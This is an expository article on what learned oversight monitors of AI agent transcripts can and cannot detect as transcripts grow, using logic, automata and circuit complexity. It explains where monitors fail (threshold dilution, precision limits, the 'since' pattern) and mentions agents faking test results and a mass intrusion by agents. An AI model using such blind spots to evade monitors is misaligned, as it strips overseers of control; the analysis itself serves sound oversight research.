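# What learned oversight classifiers can and cannot distinguish as agent transcripts grow large

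## What a monitor reads and what it means to distinguish two transcripts

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It writes some text, calls a tool such as a command shell or a file editor, receives the tool's output, and repeats this until it finishes the task. The software around the model logs every round in a transcript. A monitor is a trained classifier that reads a transcript and returns a score or verdict on whether the agent did something harmful. Monitors are now the main form of oversight for the agents that AI developers run internally, according to *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026).

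A transcript grows as the agent works, but the monitor's weights stay fixed. Some differences between two long transcripts may be undetectable with any choice of weights. Others are detectable in principle, but training does not produce weights that detect them, or they change the monitor's score too little to act on. Distinguishing these cases requires some vocabulary from logic and careful use of the word "can".

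### Three kinds of monitor

The simplest design gives a language model the whole transcript and instructions for judging it. *Back to Basics* (2026), a study of weaker models monitoring stronger ones, asks the monitor for a suspicion score from 0, for actions that fit the assigned task, to 100, for actions that are probably malicious. In one variant, the monitor must select at least ten steps as evidence about the agent's conduct. Neither version requires new training, because the prompt turns a general model into a classifier. However, a second large model must read everything the first one produced.

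An activation probe requires much less additional computation. While a language model processes text, each of its layers computes a long vector of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or a piece of one). A probe is a small classifier that turns the activations from one layer into a single score and compares that score with a threshold. The monitored model computes the activations anyway, so running the probe is the only extra computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes trained to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. These probes read what users type, which is easier to classify than an agent's transcript. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for reward hacking, where a model earns a high score by cheating on the task. On long inputs, a probe's performance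 depends heavily on how it combines thousands of per-token values into one score.

Developers also combine these designs in layers. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the bottom layer of the company's internal system and a model-based reviewer as the next, with an investigative agent, automated investigation and human responders above them.

A graph neural network instead takes as input a set of nodes and the connections between them. It starts with a vector for each node and repeatedly updates it using an aggregate of the neighbours' vectors, such as their sum or average. *G-Safeguard* (2025) applies this to groups of agents that exchange messages. Each agent is a node, and a text-embedding model turns the agent's past records into that node's starting vector. Each connection carries the history of what one agent sent another. The network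 then classifies nodes to find the agents under attack. An agent's whole history has to fit into one vector of fixed size, so much can be lost before the graph network runs. *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) addresses a similar problem. Its system, XG-Guard, keeps a vector for every token as well as one for an agent's whole response, because the single vector may miss subtle signs of malice.

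### Transcripts as words, systems as graphs

To reason about all possible transcripts at once, theorists represent each one as a word, which is a finite sequence of symbols from a fixed, finite set called the alphabet. *TraceDance* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a system that builds tests from logs of deployed agents, already treats a log this way. It represents a trace as an ordered sequence of events, (e₁, …, e_T), which can be instructions, messages, tool calls, tool results or anything else the software recorded.

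A transcript can be written as a word whose symbols are either tokens or events. With tokens, the word is exactly what a language model receives, and a single shell command takes up many positions. With events, each position stands for one step, and the symbol gives the step's type, such as "reads a secret", "uploads a file", "approval from the user" or "anything else". Event symbols make properties easy to state, but someone or something has to decide whether a given command does, for example, disable a firewall, and that is hard. Min and colleagues separate this judgement from the search for candidates. Ordinary code scans their traces for tool errors, keywords and orderings of events, and a small language model then judges whether each candidate shows the behaviour in question. The theory in this area is mostly about how a monitor combines steps across a long record. A monitor can also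 fail by misjudging a single step, which results about length do not address.

What counts as part of a transcript depends on who holds the log. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,265 sessions from 43 developers who use the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. Both programs record user messages, reasoning, visible output, tool calls and tool results, but they encrypt the reasoning, so an outside monitor working from these files would not be able to read it.

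In the same data, the model had about 119,000 tokens of history behind it at the median step. That figure is weighted toward long sessions, which contribute many more steps than short ones. The median session had only 25 tool calls, while the 99th percentile was 1,438. In about a tenth of sessions, the software also compacted the history at least once, replacing it with a summary as it neared the model's input limit, so the full record of a session can be longer than anything the agent had in view at one time. Martin and Roger report in *Classifier Context Rot* that coding agents' transcripts often exceed 500,000 tokens and that monitors miss more as transcripts grow. Hall and Thompson recount in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (2026) that after a large group of OpenAI agents broke into the model-hosting platform Hugging Face in July 2026, outside investigators from the evaluation group METR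 faced about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long.

We can represent codebases and groups of agents as labelled graphs, since neither is naturally a sequence. In a codebase, the nodes might be files, functions and variables, with labels such as "holds a secret" or "makes a network call". An edge might run from one node to another when the first calls the second or passes data to it. In a group of agents, the nodes are agents and the edges are messages. A single transcript can also be a graph if we draw an edge from each step to every later step that uses its output.

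### First-order logic

First-order logic is a small formal language for statements about such objects. On words, its variables x, y, z stand for positions. Its basic statements describe these positions. Read(x) is true when the event at position x reads a secret, and x < y is true when x comes before y. Every other statement is built from basic ones using ∧ ("and"), ∨ ("or"), ¬ ("not"), → ("if … then") and two quantifiers, ∃x ("there is a position x such that") and ∀x ("for every position x").

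Here is a formula with two quantifiers:

$$\exists x\, \exists y\, \big(\mathrm{Read}(x) \wedge \mathrm{Upload}(y) \wedge x < y\big)$$

Read aloud: there is a position x, and there is a position y, such that the event at x reads a secret, the event at y uploads something, and x comes before y. A third variable adds a condition on everything in between:

$$\exists x\, \exists y\, \big(\mathrm{Read}(x) \wedge \mathrm{Upload}(y) \wedge x < y \wedge \forall z\, ((x < z \wedge z < y) \to \neg \mathrm{Approve}(z))\big)$$

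In words, a secret is read at some position x, something is uploaded at some later position y, and no event at a position z between x and y is an approval. On graphs, the variables stand for nodes, and E(x, y), meaning "there is an edge from x to y", replaces x < y.

A given formula is either true or false of each transcript, so it picks out the set of transcripts for which it is true. A property is any set of transcripts, whether or not a first-order formula describes it. Like a network with frozen weights, a formula is fixed and finite but applies to words of every length, so it makes sense to ask which formulas a given kind of network can match.

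### Seven example properties

A monitor distinguishes two transcripts when its outputs on them differ. To compute a property, it must distinguish every transcript that has the property from every transcript that lacks it, even when the two are nearly identical. The table lists seven properties of a coding agent's transcript, each with a pair of transcripts for which the correct verdicts differ.

| Property | True of a record when | A pair to tell apart |
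|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | some step disables a firewall | a clean session; the same session with one such command added |
| Order | the agent reads a secret and later uploads something | read, upload; upload, read |
| Since | an upload happens after a secret was read, with no approval since the reading | approval, read, upload; read, approval, upload |
| Majority | more than half of the tool calls failed | 51 failures in 100 calls; 50 failures in 100 calls |
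| Matching | an identifier issued at one step is used at a distant one | ticket 4417 issued and 4417 used; ticket 4417 issued and 4471 used |
| Tracking | after a long series of swaps, account A holds the deployment role | the role ends with A; one early swap left out, and it ends with B |
| Reachability | data from a secrets file reaches an outgoing call through a chain of steps | an unbroken chain; the same chain with one link missing |

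The two formulas above express the properties order and since. For both properties, the two records in each pair contain exactly the same events, so a monitor that only counted events would give the same output on both records. Majority, by contrast, depends only on counts, and a single call can change the verdict whether there are a hundred calls or a hundred thousand.

Like order, matching involves two event types in sequence, but the monitor also has to compare the content of the two steps. A transcript may contain as many different identifiers as steps, so a fixed alphabet cannot have a symbol for each one. At the token level, each identifier is a short string, and the monitor has to compare two of them digit by digit across a long gap.

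Tracking is difficult because no step can safely be ignored. Suppose five service accounts keep trading roles. Deleting one early swap that moved the deployment role changes which account ends up with it, however many swaps follow, because each later swap only rearranges the accounts and can't turn two different assignments into the same one. Reachability is difficult because the chain may have any number of links, and each link can look harmless on its own.

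Real misbehaviour takes these forms. The behaviours that Min and colleagues catalogued include claiming that tests passed when the agent never ran them. To recognise this, a monitor must check that no test run came before the claim. Another is retrying a failed call without changing it, which a monitor must recognise by comparing the content of the two calls, as in matching.

### What "can distinguish" might mean

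The networks have a fixed architecture. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes this for the transformer, the design behind current language models. The number of layers is constant, and so is the number of attention heads, the components that move information between positions. Input length is not a parameter of the network, so the same network accepts inputs of any length, as a finite automaton does. Real systems have a maximum input size, so "any length" is an idealisation, but it is useful because it rules out solutions that work only by having a separate part for each possible input. A monitor that reasons in writing before it answers adds tokens to its own input and runs again, so the amount of computation can grow with the transcript even though the weights stay fixed.

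The claim that a monitor can tell records with the order property from records without it might mean at least five things.

Saying that a monitor can distinguish two transcripts might mean that one fixed set of weights gives the correct verdict on transcripts of every length. This is called uniform expressivity, and most theorems that match networks to logics are about it. A negative result means that no amount of data or training will let that architecture do this, while a positive result shows only that suitable weights exist.

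A weaker claim lets the network change with the length, so that one set of weights handles records of 1,000 events and another, perhaps larger, handles 2,000. Kolaitis and Sengupta's definitions allow this, since the size of the vectors and the number of bits of precision may depend on the input length. Theorists often let precision grow in proportion to the logarithm of the length, which is about the number of bits needed to write down a position (17 for a record of 119,000 tokens). If the network may grow without limit, the claim is nearly trivial, because there are only finitely many records of each length and a big enough network could store a verdict for every one. How fast the network has to grow is therefore the first thing to check in a result of this sort.

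Even if some weights would distinguish two transcripts, training may not find them. Kramár and colleagues found that probes with the same architecture varied with their random starting values, enough that they recommend training many and keeping the best. They also deliberately trained on short inputs, because training on long ones cost over ten times as much for similar results. Their training data therefore did little to select for weights that could handle long inputs.

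Someone might also mean that the monitor is right on typical records, the ones a stated random process produces with high probability. This can be of little use. If one session in ten thousand contains sabotage, a monitor that never flags anything is right 99.99% of the time. An agent that wants to get past a monitor also won't pick its actions at random. Similarly, a proof that a network fails on almost all random sequences doesn't show how well it works on real transcripts, which look nothing like random sequences.

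Finally, the scores have to differ by a usable margin. In Kolaitis and Sengupta's definition, the network accepts when its output probability is at least one half, so 0.5000001 is enough. Suppose a monitor checks whether any step disables a firewall, and its score is the share of steps that do. Flagging any score above zero is correct at every length, with the same weights. But one bad step scores 0.01 in a record of 100 steps and 0.00001 in a record of 100,000. A threshold of 0.001, chosen after looking at short sessions, would catch the first and miss the second, even though the monitor formally distinguishes both from a clean record.

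## Properties of event sequences that a transformer monitor can express

Whether a transformer can compute a property for transcripts of every length depends on seemingly minor details, such as how it rounds numbers and whether it has any information about each event's position. Under one common set of assumptions, no choice of weights can compute the "since" property (an upload after the agent read a secret, with no approval in between). A couple of layers are enough if the same network also has a measure of distance and enough numerical precision to store it.

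### What an attention head computes

At each position, a transformer's attention head scores every position it can attend to, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and returns the weighted average of the vectors at those positions. A small feedforward network then processes each position separately. These two steps make up a layer.

Real language models convert scores s into weights α with the softmax function:

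$$\alpha_{i,j} = \frac{\exp(s_{i,j})}{\sum_k \exp(s_{i,k})}$$

Every visible position gets some weight, so the output blends all of them. Theorists often study substitutes that are easier to reason about, though Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that these are not widely used in practice. Unique hard attention gives all the weight to the position with the highest score, and ties go to the most recent position. Average hard attention splits the weight equally among all positions that share the highest score.

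What a transformer monitor can express also depends on its masking, precision and position encoding. With strict masking, each position attends only to earlier ones, whereas in most real models it also attends to itself. Fixed precision, which real hardware uses, means that the number of bits per number does not change with the length of the record. A position encoding is a signal that depends on a token's position and is added to the input vectors or the attention scores. Without one, the mask is the network's only source of information about order.

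### Temporal logic and hard attention

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes a sequence from the standpoint of a single position that looks back or ahead. Two of its operators are enough for the example properties. **P** φ ("past φ") is true at a position if φ was true at some earlier one. φ **S** ψ ("φ since ψ") is true if ψ was true at some earlier position and φ has been true at every position in between. To judge a whole record, we evaluate the formula just after its last event. The order property then becomes

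$$\mathbf{P}\big(\mathrm{Upload} \wedge \mathbf{P}\,\mathrm{Read}\big)$$

and the since property becomes

$$\mathbf{P}\big(\mathrm{Upload} \wedge (\neg\mathrm{Approve}\ \mathbf{S}\ \mathrm{Read})\big).$$

In words, at some point the agent uploaded something, and at that point no approval had come since some reading of a secret.

Full LTL also has mirror-image operators for the future. Hans Kamp proved in 1968 that full LTL expresses exactly the same properties of words as first-order logic with the relation "comes before". In formal language theory, this class is known as the star-free languages, which are the sets of words that a regular expression can describe using union, concatenation and complement, but not the star ("repeat any number of times").

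Yang, Chiang and Angluin proved in 2024 that transformers with unique hard attention, strict masking and no position encoding express exactly this class. To check the since property, for example, one head at each upload gives a high score to every earlier reading of a secret and every earlier approval, and a low score to everything else. Ties go to the most recent position, so the head returns whichever of those events came last. If that was a reading, the network marks the upload as unapproved, and a further layer checks whether any upload is marked.

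### Softmax attention with fixed precision

Softmax attention has no such tie-breaking rule. If all readings and approvals get the same score, the head averages over them and loses their order. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models* (Li and Cotterell, 2025) shows that transformers with softmax attention, fixed precision, strict masking and no position encoding express exactly the properties that LTL can state using **P** as its only temporal operator. This fragment includes occurrence and order, but not "since".

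The proof that such a network cannot exceed the fragment starts from rounding. With finitely many bits there is a smallest positive number, so only a limited number of positions can have weights above zero at once. In the standard 16-bit floating-point format, the smallest positive number is 2⁻²⁴, so the limit is about 16.8 million positions. A weighted average over a bounded number of positions, each holding one of finitely many values, depends only on how many positions hold each value, up to a fixed maximum. A formula can check that at least k events of some kind occurred by nesting **P** k times.

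For the converse, the network has to compute **P** φ even when φ was true so often that all the attention weights round to zero. A head that attends equally to all earlier positions where φ held gives the correct output until the number of those positions passes the limit. Its output then drops to zero, as if φ had never been true. Li and Cotterell fix this with a second layer that attends only to positions where φ holds and where the first head detected an earlier φ. These positions are the second occurrence of φ and a limited number after it, so their weights never round to zero. The first head covers the case of a single earlier occurrence, so an "or" of the two outputs is correct at every length.

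To see why since falls outside the fragment, it helps to write the property as a finite automaton, a machine that reads events one at a time and keeps only its current state in memory. Three states are enough:

| Current state | After a reading | After an approval | After an upload | After anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear (start) | Exposed | Clear | Clear | Clear |
| Exposed | Exposed | Clear | Alarm | Exposed |
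| Alarm | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm |

The record has the since property if the automaton ends in the alarm state. No smaller automaton works, because an upload has different consequences in each of the first two states. Li and Cotterell prove that a property belongs to the past-only fragment exactly when its smallest automaton never returns to a state it has left. This automaton does return, since a reading moves it from clear to exposed and an approval moves it back to clear. The automaton for order only moves forward, from "nothing yet" to "secret read" to "secret read, then upload".

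One lemma also gives two transcripts for which any past-only formula with **P** operators nested at most K deep has the same truth value, though only the second transcript has the since property. In the first, the agent reads a secret and gets approval K times in a row, then uploads. In the second, it does the same, but reads a secret once more before the upload without getting approval.

K may be very large, though. The formula equivalent to a given transformer may have to count up to the transformer's limit of millions of positions, with one nested operator per count. The theorem therefore guarantees failure only at some length, possibly far beyond any real transcript, and there may be weights that work for every record a monitor will process. But training may not find them. Li and Cotterell's trained networks failed on properties outside the fragment within 500 symbols, where the rounding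 limit played no part.

### How distance information changes the result

Most deployed models have position encodings, which extend the logic with whatever positional facts they encode. An encoding that marks only neighbouring positions lets a network detect that two tokens are adjacent, which the past-only fragment cannot express. This helps with reading an identifier digit by digit but not with the "since" operator, because any number of unrelated events can separate the last approval from the upload.

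A penalty for distance does help a softmax head tell whether a reading or an approval came last. Suppose that at each upload, the head gives a score of minus infinity to everything except earlier readings and approvals, and lowers the score of those by ln 3 for every position further back. Each position further back then divides an event's weight by 3. All events before the most recent reading or approval together have at most 1/3 + 1/9 + 1/27 + … = 1/2 of that event's weight, so the most recent one gets at least two thirds of the total. If a reading contributes +1 and an approval −1, the head's output is at least 1/3 when the last of them was a reading and at most −1/3 when it was an approval, however long the transcript is.

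But the scores have to be exact. A head that attends to a position 100,000 back must distinguish that distance from 100,001, which takes about 17 bits. The 16-bit format bfloat16 skips some whole numbers above 256, so a reading and an approval that are adjacent but far back in the record can get equal weights, and the head then cannot distinguish which came first. This is one reason theorists let precision grow with the logarithm of the length.

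### Counting

Neither LTL nor its past-only fragment can express majority, which requires comparing two counts that may grow without limit. The programming language C-RASP, which Yang and Chiang introduced in 2024, can. A C-RASP program assigns values to each position i using only the events up to i. Each line defines either a count, such as the number of earlier positions where some condition holds, or a true-or-false value. Programs may add, subtract and compare counts, and combine conditions with "and", "or" and "not". Majority takes three lines:

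$$\begin{aligned} F(i) &= \#\{j \le i : \mathrm{FailedCall}(j)\} \\ C(i) &= \#\{j \le i : \mathrm{Call}(j)\} \\ M(i) &= \big(F(i) + F(i) > C(i)\big) \end{aligned}$$

The verdict is the value of M at the last position. A softmax head that weights all positions equally returns the fraction of positions that are failed calls, and the feedforward network can compare that with half the fraction that are calls. Precision also matters here because one extra failure among n events changes the fraction by only 1/n. Yang and Chiang showed how to turn C-RASP programs into transformers if precision is high enough. According to Li and Cotterell, Yang and Chiang also showed that softmax transformers with fixed precision can express nothing beyond C-RASP.

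C-RASP contains the past-only fragment, because **P** φ means that the count of earlier φ positions is at least one. It does not contain the since property. Huang and colleagues proved in 2025 that a C-RASP program cannot in general determine which of two kinds of event came last when unrelated events may follow. A program could use the difference between the two counts if secret reads and approvals strictly alternated, but an agent may read five secrets in a row and then get one approval.

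C-RASP cannot express matching either. If a transcript is cut in two, the first half affects values in the second half only through the program's counts at the cut. A fixed program has a fixed number of counts, each no larger than the transcript length n, so together they carry at most a constant times log n bits. If the first half could have issued any subset of m tickets, the program would need m bits to record which ones. When the number of possible tickets is small and fixed, a long formula can cover each ticket separately, but no single formula or program can cover an unlimited number of tickets.

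### Circuit bounds

Softmax transformers can express much more when their numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the sequence length, and the known limits on what they can express come from circuit theory. A Boolean circuit is a network of logic gates without loops. AC0 is the class of properties that constant-depth circuits can compute with AND, OR and NOT gates, where the number of gates may grow polynomially with the input length and each gate may have any number of inputs. TC0 also allows majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1.

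Kolaitis and Sengupta explain that the proofs work by building a small circuit for each operation in a layer and connecting these circuits. Because the number of layers is constant, the whole circuit has constant depth. Unique hard attention only selects a position, so AND, OR and NOT gates are enough. Averaging n numbers of about log n bits each takes majority gates. Softmax transformers with logarithmic precision therefore stay inside TC0, while those with fixed precision stay inside AC0.

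TC0 also corresponds to first-order logic with a majority quantifier ("for more than half of all positions x") and a predicate for reading the binary digits of a position. Occurrence, order, "since" and majority are easy to state in this logic. So is matching, because arithmetic on positions lets a formula compare identifiers starting at x and y by checking that the symbols at x + k and y + k are equal for every offset k within the identifier.

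Tracking and reachability are both outside AC0, but nobody has proved whether either is outside TC0. If two accounts swap a role back and forth, who ends up with it depends on whether the number of swaps is odd or even, and circuit theorists proved in the 1980s that AC0 cannot compute this. A graph can encode the same question, so reachability is outside AC0 as well. A theorem that David Barrington proved in 1986 implies that tracking with five accounts is as hard as any problem in NC1, the class of circuits with two-input gates and depth proportional to log n. Reachability in a directed graph is as hard as any problem in NL, the class of problems that a nondeterministic machine can solve with memory proportional to log n. Tracking is therefore outside TC0 exactly if TC0 differs from NC1, and reachability is outside TC0 exactly if TC0 differs from NL.

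As of August 2026, no one had proved that TC0 differs from NC1 or from NL. Kolaitis and Sengupta then listed as open whether TC0 equals PTIME, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. Either separation would have settled that question, because NC1 and NL both lie inside PTIME. AI systems have since settled several neighbouring problems. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), a post by the theorist Lance Fortnow, describes a large release of proofs by OpenAI in October. The catalogue *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 40 groups of results from that release in theoretical computer science. One is that randomness adds no power to computation in logarithmic memory, but none separates TC0 from NC1 or NL. In November, AI-written proofs separated VP from VNP, two classes of arithmetic circuits. That result does not carry over to Boolean circuits, as Fortnow explains in Computational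 Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026).

The two separations still appear to be open. Most theorists expect both to hold, but expectations of this kind have become less reliable. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, an assumption about the difficulty of logical satisfiability that researchers had used to derive many other hardness results.

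In the table of results, "exact" means that the transformers can express everything in the class and nothing else. "At least" means that they can express everything in the class and perhaps more, and "at most" means that they can express nothing outside the class and perhaps not all of it. The results for matching and reachability assume an unlimited supply of identifiers.

| Assumptions about the transformer | Logic or class | Result | Properties in the class | Properties outside it |
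|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax attention, fixed precision, strict masking, no position encoding | LTL with only "past" | Exact | Occurrence, order | Since, majority, matching, tracking, reachability |
| Unique hard attention, strict masking, no position encoding | Full LTL (star-free languages) | Exact | Occurrence, order, since | Majority, matching, tracking, reachability |
| Masked softmax attention, precision high enough to hold counts | C-RASP | At least | Occurrence, order, majority | Since, matching, tracking, reachability |
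| Softmax attention with fixed precision, or unique hard attention with any precision | AC0 | At most | Occurrence, order, since, matching | Majority, tracking, reachability |
| Softmax attention, logarithmic precision | TC0 (first-order logic with majority quantifiers) | At most | Occurrence, order, since, majority, matching | Tracking if TC0 ≠ NC1, reachability if TC0 ≠ NL |
| Average hard attention, logarithmic precision, polynomially many written reasoning steps | PTIME | Exact | All seven | None |

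### A limit at a definite size

Unlike these classes, a theorem that Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou proved in 2024 gives a length at which a particular model must fail, though only for transformers with a single attention layer. The theorem concerns function composition, which means looking something up and then using the answer for another lookup.

Suppose a transcript contains n lines recording which ticket each job used and n lines recording which account opened each ticket. It ends with a question about which account opened the ticket that one particular job used. The layer has H heads, each returning a vector of d numbers with p bits of precision.

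A head's output is a weighted sum of vectors divided by the sum of the weights. The ticket–account lines contribute d numbers to the weighted sum and one number to the sum of weights, so everything the final position learns from those lines fits into H(d + 1)p bits. In a single layer, these bits do not depend on the job–ticket lines, because the scores and vectors come directly from the individual lines and the question. For a fixed question, the job's ticket could be any of the n tickets. The bits must therefore contain the right account for every ticket, which amounts to the complete list. There are nⁿ possible lists of accounts, and telling them all apart takes n log₂ n bits. So the layer must fail on some transcripts whenever

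$$n \log_2 n > H(d+1)p.$$

If the inequality holds, two different lists produce the same bits. These lists differ on at least one ticket. If the job in question used that ticket, the layer gives the same answer for both lists, so it is wrong for one of them.

With 64 heads of width 128 and 16 bits of precision, the capacity is 64 × 129 × 16 = 132,096 bits. The left side exceeds this when n is about 9,950, or about 260 with one head. 99% of the coding sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected had no more than 1,438 tool calls. If each call in a session of that length introduced one new ticket, the full list would need about 15,000 bits, roughly a ninth of the 64-head layer's capacity. The theorem does not apply to an activation probe with one attention layer either, since the activations it reads already mix information from many positions.

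With two layers, the final position can look up the job's ticket in the first layer and use it to look up the account in the second. Longer chains of lookups are subject to a weaker limit. Chen, Peng and Wu showed in 2024 that for any fixed number of layers, there is a chain about as long as the network is deep that a masked transformer can follow only if its width grows as a power of the input length. The power shrinks as layers are added, so the theorem gives no useful number for a model with dozens of layers. No such bound is known for transformers without masking. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that one would imply new limits on constant-depth circuits, which would be a breakthrough.

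### Written reasoning

A monitor that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict (chain of thought) can avoid these limits because its computation no longer has constant depth.

To track who holds the deployment role, the monitor can write down the current holder after each swap. For each new entry, it needs only the previous entry and the next swap, both of which attention can look up. This takes one entry per swap, so a session with 1,438 tool calls would need at most 1,438 entries if each call made at most one swap. Reachability takes at most a polynomial number of steps, since ordinary graph search runs in polynomial time.

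The properties a transformer monitor can recognise depend heavily on how much it writes. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that softmax transformers with logarithmic precision remain inside TC0 if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length. For a transcript of 119,000 tokens, the logarithm is about 17, so under these bounds a bare suspicion score or a one-line justification adds no power. With a number of steps proportional to the input length, average-hard-attention transformers can compute every function that takes linear time, and nothing that takes more than quadratic time. With polynomially many steps, they can recognise exactly the properties in PTIME.

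In the proofs, the transformer uses the text it has written as memory. To simulate a Turing machine, a device that reads and writes symbols on a tape, the transformer writes one entry for each step. It adds up the past movements to find the machine's current position on the tape, searches for the most recent entry written at that position, and reads the symbol. A monitor that keeps a running list of which secrets are still exposed would use its own notes in much the same way.

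These statements again describe what some setting of the weights can do, and a trained monitor may still write a wrong entry. When the monitor is tracking state, an early mistake carries through to the end because every later entry builds on it. An activation probe writes no entries, so it can benefit only if the monitored model has already worked out the intermediate states in its own reasoning.

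### Whether TC0 is too generous a bound

TC0 is a large class that contains sorting, integer multiplication and five of the seven example properties. It excludes the other two only if a conjecture holds. A critic could reasonably say that such a bound rules out almost nothing a monitor has to do.

The critic's case is even stronger at realistic lengths. To track a sequence of swaps, each position could first record the effect of its own swap. Successive layers would then combine that record with the one stored one position back, then two, then four, and so on. After k layers, each position holds the combined effect of the last 2ᵏ swaps, so 11 layers cover 1,438 swaps and 17 cover 119,000. The conjectured impossibility concerns one fixed network on records of unlimited length, so a model with a few dozen layers may still have suitable weights for every record it will ever read.

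Still, a property being in TC0 does not mean that a real monitor can compute it. The known constructions that cover all of TC0 need vectors whose size grows polynomially with the input, which no deployed model has. The finer results are more informative for the other properties. They show that *since* depends on tracking distance accurately and *majority* depends on having enough precision to register a single call. Both can become inadequate as a transcript grows.

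Occurrence is in every class in the table, including the weakest. The architecture's expressive limits therefore do not explain why a monitor misses a single harmful action in a transcript of 500,000 tokens, as happened in the experiments of Martin and Roger. Either training did not find the right weights, or the one event moved the score too little to cross the threshold.

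## Properties of codebases and interaction graphs that a graph network can express

A graph network takes the connections in a codebase or a group of agents as part of its input, whereas a transformer monitor has to recover them from a long text. But a graph network moves information along those connections only one step per layer, so it cannot express some fairly simple properties, such as whether one node can be reached from another.

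### The update equation and colour refinement

Each node v starts with a vector x⁽⁰⁾ that encodes its labels. Layer ℓ then computes

$$x_v^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{comb}\Big(x_v^{(\ell-1)},\ \mathrm{agg}\,\{\!\{\, x_u^{(\ell-1)} : u \in N(v) \,\}\!\}\Big)$$

where N(v) is the set of v's neighbours. The double braces stand for a multiset, a collection without order in which the same vector may occur several times. The aggregation function agg is usually a sum, mean or maximum, and comb is usually a small feedforward network. After the last layer, a threshold on each node's vector gives a verdict on that node. For a verdict on the whole graph, the network first pools the vectors of all nodes.

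Colour refinement, also called the one-dimensional Weisfeiler–Leman test, does the same thing with symbols instead of vectors:

1. Give every node a colour that stands for its label.
2. In each round, give every node a new colour that depends on its old colour and the multiset of its neighbours' colours. Two nodes get the same new colour only if they agree on both.
3. Stop when a round splits no group of same-coloured nodes, and compare how many nodes of each colour two graphs have.

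In a chain of five identical agents, the first round separates the two ends, which have one neighbour each, from the three agents between them. The second round separates the middle agent from the two beside it, which are each next to an end. A third round makes no further distinctions.

If two nodes have the same colour after ℓ rounds, they have the same vector after ℓ layers, whatever the weights, because comb and agg received identical inputs at every step. Conversely, if colour refinement separates two nodes, some network does too. Luo and Virtema (2026), in *Unifying approach to uniform expressivity of graph neural networks*, credit this converse to two groups working in 2019.

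### One ring of six agents or two groups of three

Suppose one system has six identical agents passing messages around a single ring, and another has six identical agents in two closed groups of three. The difference matters for security because an injected instruction could spread to all six agents in the first system but only three in the second. A graph network gives both systems the same output, because all twelve agents have exactly two neighbours and so have the same colour at the start and after every round. Adding layers doesn't help, and neither does adding the number of agents or the number of links per agent as a feature, since these are six and two in both systems.

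If one agent in each system is marked, a graph network with two layers can tell the systems apart. After one round, both systems still have the same colour counts: one marked agent, its two neighbours and three others. The second round separates them because each neighbour of the marked agent is also next to one of the three others in the ring, but next to the marked agent's other neighbour in a group of three.

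Structural features can also distinguish groups of three from the ring. Each agent in a group of three belongs to one triangle, while no agent in the ring belongs to any. A three-step random walk returns to its starting point with probability 1/4 in a group of three and never in the ring. Luo and Virtema's template networks generalise triangle counting by aggregating over all the ways to fit a small pattern around a node. The designer has to choose the patterns in advance, so this is most useful when the suspicious pattern is already known.

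Unique identifiers make every node different, so they may be a more general fix, depending on the kind of network. *How Expressive Are Graph Neural Networks in the Presence of Node Identifiers?* (Soeteman, Benedikt and colleagues, 2026) examines what identifiers add if the verdict may depend only on the graph and not on which identifier each node has. With arbitrary combination functions and sum aggregation, networks with identifiers can express every property of a node's surroundings up to a fixed distance. With continuous combination functions, which include ordinary feedforward networks with ReLU activations, identifiers add nothing if the network must give a positive score to every "yes" and a negative score to every "no".

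Suppose three agents in a closed group have the identifiers 1, 2 and 3, and the six agents around the ring have 1, 2, 3, 1.001, 2.001 and 3.001. If the small differences shrank to zero, the identifiers around the ring would be 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, and each agent's neighbours at every distance would have the same identifiers as those of its counterpart in the closed group. A continuous network's scores for the ring and the group therefore converge as the differences shrink. If the group scores +0.4, the ring scores close to +0.4 when the differences are small enough, so one of the two verdicts is wrong.

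This matters for detectors that use text embeddings as node features. Two agents rarely write exactly the same text, so their embeddings are rarely identical and can act much like identifiers. A network may then separate two structures in its training data by memorising incidental differences in wording, without computing anything about the structure.

### Graded modal logic and two-variable counting logic

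Colour refinement determines which pairs of graphs at least one network can separate. Graded modal logic is the tool for studying which properties a single network can compute on graphs of every size.

Graded modal logic describes a graph from the standpoint of one node, much as LTL describes a sequence from one position. Its formulas combine node labels using "and", "or", "not" and the operator ◇≥k φ, which is true at a node if at least k of its neighbours satisfy φ. If edges run from each function to the functions it calls, the formula

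$$\mathrm{Secret} \wedge \Diamond^{\geq 2}\big(\mathrm{Network} \wedge \neg \Diamond^{\geq 1}\,\mathrm{Check}\big)$$

is true of a function that holds a secret and calls at least two functions that make network calls without calling a check.

Barceló and colleagues proved in 2020 that, among node properties definable in first-order logic, graph networks of the kind described so far express exactly those of graded modal logic. To build a network from a formula, reserve one component of the vector for each part of the formula, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For ◇≥k φ, the network computes

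$$\min\Big(1,\ \max\big(0,\ \textstyle\sum_{u \in N(v)} \varphi_u - k + 1\big)\Big)$$

which is 1 if at least k neighbours satisfy φ and 0 otherwise. Operators nested inside one another need successive layers.

The restriction to first-order properties is necessary because sum networks can also compare counts. For example, no first-order formula expresses "more than half of this agent's contacts are flagged", which is a local version of majority. *A Logic for Reasoning about Aggregate-Combine Graph Neural Networks* (Nunn, Sälzer et al., 2024) defines a logic with linear inequalities over neighbour counts that exactly matches sum networks with integer weights and values clipped between 0 and 1. The paper also gives an algorithm that decides whether such a network ever accepts a node that violates a given specification. An auditor could use it to check whether a small detector would, on some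 graph, clear an agent with three flagged contacts. The problem is PSPACE-complete, so the check is unlikely to be practical for a large detector.

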